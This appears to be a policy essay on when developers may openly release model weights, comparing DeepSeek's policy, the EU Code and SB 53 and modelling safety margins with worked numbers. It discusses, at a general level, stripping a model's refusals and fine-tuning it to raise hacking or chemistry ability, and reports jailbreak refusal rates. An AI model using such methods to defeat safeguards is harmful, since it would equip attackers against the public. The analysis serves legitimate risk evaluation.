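DeepSeek published its own policy on 3 December 2026. According to 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026), the 12-page document assigns each model a level in each of four fields: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. A model weaker than the strongest open model can be published after routine checks. One that matches or beats that model needs further analysis and the approval of an internal ethics committee. If a model reaches the level of the leading closed models, DeepSeek may publish the weights only if it has recorded a safety margin between the remaining risk and a red line. DeepSeek would also test every model meant for open release as people would download it, without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers.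 Press accounts of the policy mention no retraining to remove the model's own refusals or add dangerous skills, so DeepSeek could apparently comply by testing only the released weights. According to *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and does not promise to publish its full analysis of the margin. The policy's status is uncertain, because 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) reported on 4 December that the document was no longer on DeepSeek's website.

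### What a usable standard would specify

If a rule required a worst-case test without specifying the details, developers could run very different tests and all claim to have complied. The table shows how much of the necessary detail each text supplies. The safe harbour column covers the proposal's summary, and the DeepSeek column relies on press accounts.

| | EU Code | SB 53 | Safe-harbour proposal | DeepSeek's policy |
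|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altered version | Versions with few or no safeguards; dangerous training not explicit | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Server filters off; no retraining reported |
| Attacker's budget | Should match relevant attackers; no figure | None | None | None reported |
| Fields tested | CBRN, hacking, manipulation, loss of control | Catastrophic risks, including weapons and cyberattacks | None named | Hacking, chemistry and biology, manipulation, loss of control |
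| Comparison models | Reference model, for exemptions | None | None | Strongest open model and leading closed models |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Measurable levels that the developer sets | Developer describes its own | Implied by "pass", but not given | Relative levels and red lines, without fixed numbers |
| Outside review | Required, with exemptions | Developer describes any it uses | Required | Internal committee, with outside experts if needed |
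| Publication | Full report to the regulator; public summary if necessary | Framework and transparency report | Not mentioned | Summary of results in the model card |

The biggest omission is the attacker's budget. Specifying only a sum of money would not be enough, since researchers have greatly improved a model's hacking ability with about $16 of computing, while OpenAI spent far more for small gains. A standard would also need to specify the attacker's staff, time and data. For example, it might allow testers four engineers, three months, $1 million of computing and anything they can download. A second run with one engineer and $1,000 would show whether many more people could create the same danger.

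Most of the texts name broadly similar fields, but a list is useful only if the developer has to report on every item. A good standard would let a developer leave out a field, as OpenAI did with chemistry, only if it disclosed and explained the omission.

DeepSeek's policy is the most specific about comparison models. Under its method, a model that is mediocre overall can still get a high level in the one field where it is strong, which avoids a common mistake. But comparing models as their developers released them would repeat the main flaw in OpenAI's biology comparison, where only gpt-oss had extra training. A standard should require the same fine-tuning for at least one strong rival model.

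The EU Code does the most to fix thresholds in advance. Signatories must define measurable risk levels, including at least one that the model has not reached, and finalise the framework that contains them at least two weeks before the model goes on the market. The AI Office gets an unredacted copy, so a company in OpenAI's position could keep its exact thresholds from the public but not from the regulator. However, a developer could still finish most of its tests before the two-week deadline, see the scores and then choose a threshold just above them. It would be safer to fix the thresholds before the first dangerous training run.

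The Code normally requires review by independent outside evaluators. The encyclopaedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes two exemptions, one for models similar to a reference model and one for developers that can't find a qualified evaluator. After release, signatories must give outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards, "such as the helpful-only model version, if it exists". The condition "if it exists" matters less for open models than for hosted ones because outsiders can make a helpful-only version from the public weights, but by then their review can't affect the release.

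The Code's reporting rules would fill many of the gaps in Thinking Machines' account of Inkling. A developer must tell the AI Office how it elicited the model's capabilities, what the model scored and how the model compared with human experts. It must also include at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. The public may get only a summary. Withholding dangerous answers and training recipes is reasonable, but publishing total scores, refusal rates and the names of rival models would help outsiders far more than it would help an attacker.

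### The cost for small developers

The texts protect small companies mainly through lighter requirements. SB 53 applies its main duties only to developers above the revenue threshold. Under the EU Code, small and medium-sized developers can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help with some duties. This keeps their costs down, but a developer's limited budget does not make its model safer.

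Much of the expense of OpenAI's test came from components such as the human baselines and the reinforcement learning system, which a small developer would not need to recreate. Removing a model's refusals is cheap by comparison. If organisations shared their tests and training systems, the main costs of testing each new model would be computing and some expert time.

Suppose it costs $3 million to build the tests and training data, and $200,000 to run them on one model. Ten developers working separately would spend $32 million. If they shared the cost of building the tests and data, they would spend $5 million altogether, or $500,000 each. These figures are invented, but sharing would save a lot whenever preparation is most of the cost.

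Half a million dollars would still be too much for many universities and non-profits. They could start with a cheaper screening test, removing the model's refusals and running the shared questions. If the model scored far below fine-tuned versions of existing open models, it could skip the full test. If it came close to their scores, it would go on to the dangerous training, perhaps at public expense.

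A shared service could also compare models better than any one company, because it could give every model the same fine-tuning. It could include Chinese models whose developers had never asked for a test, since it could download them. OpenAI lacked the capacity to fine-tune every model this way, but a service could do it once for each important model and let every later developer use the results.

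There are serious objections to relying on one service. If its method missed a good way to improve a model's hacking ability, it would underestimate every model it tested. Developers might learn to score well on its tests. It would also attract thieves, because it would hold many companies' unreleased weights and deliberately dangerous versions of them. A government service would face political pressure, for instance to approve domestic models quickly so that they could compete with Chinese ones.

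Most of these problems are reasons to have several testing organisations with strong security, rather than to leave each small developer to manage alone. CAISI and the EU's AI Office are obvious candidates to run or fund a shared testing service, and the Code encourages companies to share evaluation methods and infrastructure. But neither the Code nor SB 53 sets up a service to run worst-case fine-tuning for developers before release. Large companies can afford their own tests and should keep running them, since a second team with different methods may find what the first one missed. A shared test would cost a small developer much less than copying OpenAI's, and it would provide much more information than an exemption.

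## How much margin an irreversible release needs

An open release needs a larger safety margin than a hosted one because the same mistake does more harm. Tse and colleagues accept this and argue that developers should treat an open model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a hosted one. They leave the size of the difference to an overall judgement about who is likely to attack, how people will use the model and how well society could cope. A simple calculation helps show what the margin should depend on.

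### Why the same mistake costs more

Suppose a developer has tested a new model, judged it safe enough, and must decide whether to release it now or wait for better evidence. Let q be the chance that this judgment is wrong and the model is dangerous, and let H be the harm it would then do. Nobody can withdraw public weights, so an open release has an expected harm of qH. The developer of a hosted model can shut it off once the danger becomes clear. If only a fraction f of the harm happens before then, the expected harm is fqH.

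Waiting also deprives people of the benefit, b, that they would have had from the model in the meantime. If waiting would certainly reveal the error, the developer should delay an open release when qH is greater than b, and a hosted release when fqH is greater than b. The table compares these quantities using invented values of q = 0.05, H = 100, f = 0.1 and b = 2.

| | Open release | Hosted release |
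|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of releasing now | 0.05 × 100 = 5 | 0.1 × 0.05 × 100 = 0.5 |
| Benefit lost by waiting | 2 | 2 |
| Better choice | Wait | Release |
| Highest q at which to release | 2 per cent | 20 per cent |

On the same evidence, the developer should host the model now but hold back the weights, because it needs to be 98 per cent sure of its estimate before an open release and only 80 per cent sure before a hosted one.

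These percentages imply margins on a test score. If errors in the score follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points, the model must score about 10 points below the danger level to keep q under 2 per cent, and about 4 points below to keep it under 20 per cent. If the possible harm were ten times larger, the open release would need a margin of about 14 points. These margins are probably too small, because large errors may be more common than a bell curve predicts, and testers who miss a good attack method always get a score that is too low.

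The fine-tuned gpt-oss model scored 10.7 points below the expert baseline on TroubleshootingBench. That test has only 52 questions, so the choice of questions alone gives a standard deviation of about 6 points, and a 2 per cent limit would require a gap of about 12. On ProtocolQA the gap was almost 26 points, and the same limit would require only 9. The expert baselines are not themselves danger levels, but ProtocolQA left much more room for error than TroubleshootingBench.

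Economists reach a similar conclusion about business investment. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which applies their work to companies adopting AI, explains that a firm considering an irreversible investment with an uncertain return should generally want more than a positive expected profit. Waiting is valuable because the firm can learn more before it pays. But a firm that invests too early mostly loses its own money, while much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who had no say in its release.

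### How much a shutdown saves

A company can disable a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two hosted models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all customers worldwide because it couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time. Anthropic could have done the same if it had discovered a mistake in its safety estimate.

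A shutdown prevents less harm if the attacker already has what they need. A group running a months-long hacking campaign would lose its tool, but someone who had a working set of instructions would keep them. In the second case, f is close to 1, and the hosted model needs nearly as large a margin as the open one. Theft of the hosted model's weights would have the same effect.

### What waiting can and cannot reveal

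The calculation assumes that waiting would reveal any error, which is optimistic. If the developer had only a 30 per cent chance of finding the error, waiting would avoid an expected harm of 1.5 instead of 5. That is less than the 2 lost by waiting, so the developer should publish.

More testing may not settle the matter. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, who told the Canadian House of Commons that current tests can show an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". It also cites Anthropic's warning in February 2026 that it might soon be unable to clearly rule out that a model had reached its next danger level.

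A delay is easiest to defend when the developer knows how it would use the time. With more time before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI could have fine-tuned rival open models in the same way or studied what novices could do with the fine-tuned version of gpt-oss. Either would have been much more useful than another month of the same tests.

### What defenders lose

The value of b should include what defenders could have done with the weights. Tse and colleagues point out that defenders can adapt open models and run them on their own machines to look for vulnerabilities or respond to an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. If including this benefit raised b from 2 to 6, the developer in the example should publish immediately, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

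*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) examines this objection with a mathematical model. If a developer withholds its weights, other people look for substitutes. They might steal a model, train a smaller one to copy a hosted one, or wait for a competitor's release. In the baseline, Commey assumes that sophisticated attackers find an adequate substitute sooner than ordinary defenders because they have more resources. The attackers take about 1.05 years on average, and the defenders about 1.43 years.

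With those figures, 61 per cent of the sophisticated attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders would have a substitute after one year without a release. Publishing the weights would give access to the remaining 39 per cent of these attackers and 50 per cent of the defenders. Restriction would therefore hold back a larger share of the defenders, whom it was meant to protect, than of the sophisticated attackers.

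But opportunistic attackers, who lack the means to steal or copy a model, would gain the most. Almost none of them would otherwise have had a substitute, so nearly all would get the capability from the release. Commey therefore does not conclude that developers should publish. Each of the four release policies in the analysis, from controlled access to minimally restricted weights, comes out best under some assumptions. The analysis also assumes the time to find a substitute rather than measuring it.

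Whether the benefit to defenders outweighs the harm probably differs between fields. A company can use an open model to find a flaw in its software and repair it the same week, but developing a new vaccine takes much longer. Zhang notes that even in hacking, an attacker needs only one successful exploit while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites early polling in which experts tended to think AI would favour attackers in the short term. The benefit to defenders is a good reason to publish some models, but a developer should estimate it for the danger in question instead of assuming that it cancels the harm.

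### Why an estimate ages

OpenAI tested gpt-oss in the summer of 2025. Sixteen months later, anyone can still download the same weights, but an attacker has tools and data that the testers didn't have. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses the term "capability overhang" for post-release improvements that take a model well beyond what its first safety tests showed.

Some of these improvements, such as better software for keeping an AI agent on track during a long task, need no training. Others come from new training data. Kaunismaa and colleagues made a Llama model better at harmful chemistry by training it on a stronger model's answers, and the models that could supply such answers have improved a great deal since 2025.

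Computing also gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75 per cent on a test of graduate-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another model did it for 0.04 cents. The decline is fastest when a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold two years later.

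These figures are for running models, not fine-tuning them, and they include the savings from switching to newer, more efficient models. Someone fine-tuning gpt-oss can't switch, so they benefit mainly from cheaper computing. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of AI falls six times as fast as the cost of computing. If they are comparing compound rates of decline, computing gets about a third cheaper each year, and a $1 million fine-tuning run would cost roughly $425,000 after two years. If the cost fell 13-fold a year, the same run would cost about $6,000, so applying the 13-fold figure to fine-tuning would greatly exaggerate how fast an estimate goes out of date.

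Even slow improvement in attackers' methods can use up a margin. Suppose a developer publishes a model 10 points below the danger level, and better methods add 4 points a year to what an attacker can get from it. The model reaches the danger level after two and a half years. If the developer needed those 10 points to allow for errors in its test, it should have added another 12 to cover the first three years after release.

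The same progress tends to reduce a model's marginal risk, because attackers have less reason to choose it once newer open models appear, even if they could get more out of it than before. An attacker with plenty of computing power would probably not start with gpt-oss now, but one with a single graphics card might, because gpt-oss was designed to run on one.

Developers should still retest old models. Tse and colleagues say that if an open model turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, the response has to come from the wider ecosystem. Defenders could learn from a new test what to prepare for. Before publishing another model, the developer would also learn how far its original estimate had fallen short.

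### Seven small steps

Comparing each release only with the models already available can hide a large total increase. Suppose the best open model scores 50 on a hazard test and the danger level is 70. Seven releases follow, each scoring 3 points higher than the last. The seventh scores 71, above the danger level, but its developer can truthfully say that it adds no more than the first one did. If the test's margin of error is 5 points, no developer in the series could be confident that its model was more dangerous than the one before.

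The seven models might come from seven companies, each treating its competitors' latest release as the baseline. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open releases could push the frontier to High or Critical "even without any clear step change improvements". By their own account, gpt-oss may have been a small step of this kind in biology.

Equal increases in a model's test score don't necessarily mean equal increases in harm. If making a weapon takes five stages and a model can already help with four of them, a small improvement in the fifth could matter more than all the earlier improvements.

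A fixed baseline would make the change visible. For example, developers could agree to compare every new model with the best open model from a particular date and allow an increase of no more than 10 points. In the example, the first three releases would pass and the fourth would fail because its score of 62 would exceed the limit of 60. Tse and colleagues suggest a less strict approach, in which developers periodically review whether cumulative progress has changed the appropriate threshold for release. Either approach works only if most developers follow it. Once one company has published a model that scores 68, the next developer can reasonably question whether withholding its own model would achieve anything.

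### When an equal model is already downloadable

If attackers can already download an equally dangerous model, withholding another prevents little harm, so H should include only the harm that the new release adds. If 90 per cent of the harm would happen anyway, H falls from 100 to 10 and the expected harm of an open release falls from 5 to 0.5. That is less than the 2 lost by waiting, so the developer should publish even though it can never withdraw the weights.

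A comparison with existing models can also stay accurate despite some mistakes that would make an absolute estimate wrong. If OpenAI's researchers missed an effective way to make gpt-oss more dangerous, the same method might well have worked on Kimi K2. Both models would then be more dangerous than they seemed, but the difference between them might hardly change.

Opponents of restrictions also argue that holding back American models sends users elsewhere. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* describes the 18-day shutdown of Anthropic's two models as a boost to Chinese developers of cheaper open models with similar capabilities. According to a Lawfare article, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations have signed a letter warning the US government against broad restrictions on open models. NVIDIA and Meta publish such models, so they have an interest in the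 outcome, but that doesn't make the argument wrong.

The strength of the argument depends on what the substitute is. If an equally capable model is already free to download, even an opportunistic attacker can get it. If the only such model is hosted, a well-funded group may be able to copy or steal it, but most people can't, so publishing the weights would give them access they don't have. A developer that expects a competitor to publish an equally capable model in six months can still delay the danger by six months by withholding its own, which might be worthwhile if defenders used the time.

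The developer also has to show that the other model is equally capable after the same fine-tuning. A company with the most capable model in the world can't use this argument, because no equal exists, and its release could also add the most harm.

### From below High to Critical in thirteen months

In August 2025, Wallace and colleagues wrote that all the models they had evaluated were "meaningfully below" High in cybersecurity. OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in February 2026. That August, the company said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, a model still in development, had reached Critical. It confirmed that rating on 1 September and released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra, but kept the weights private.

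A model reaches Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, as Astra can, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. In OpenAI's tests, Astra scored 100 per cent on a benchmark of turning known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious browser-engine flaws disclosed more recently. In that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. It also built an attack that could run commands on a computer when its browser opened a malicious file.

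The next developer of a strong open model can't assume, as OpenAI reasonably could in 2025, that hacking is a lesser concern than biology. It would need to compare its model's hacking ability with that of equally fine-tuned open rivals, using tests hard enough to reveal differences between them. OpenAI did not make this comparison for gpt-oss.

Zhang cites an Epoch AI estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If the same gap applies to hacking, open models would match OpenAI's first High model between August 2026 and February 2027, and Astra between March and September 2027. This is a rough projection from general ability, and the gap in hacking could be different. Small size may offer little protection, since Wallace and colleagues think even small open models might eventually reach High.

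OpenAI released Astra because it judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of the requests in jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for an earlier model. OpenAI also runs separate programs to detect misuse, applies stricter rules to risky accounts, and limits who can use the most advanced hacking abilities. OpenAI could not rely on any of these safeguards once the weights were public, so it is hard to see how it could openly release a model as capable as Astra under its present framework.

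That could change as defences improve. The definition of Critical refers to well-protected systems, and a model that can break into many of them in 2026 may find far fewer flaws after defenders have spent two years using similar models to repair their software. Thinking Machines Lab likewise says that, in general, a model held back today can become less risky later. Waiting can then be worthwhile even if it reveals nothing about the model. If repairs halved H from 100 to 50, the expected harm of the open release in the example would fall from 5 to 2.5, a reduction larger than the 2 lost by waiting. This depends on people making the repairs, and old systems that nobody updates would be as exposed as before.
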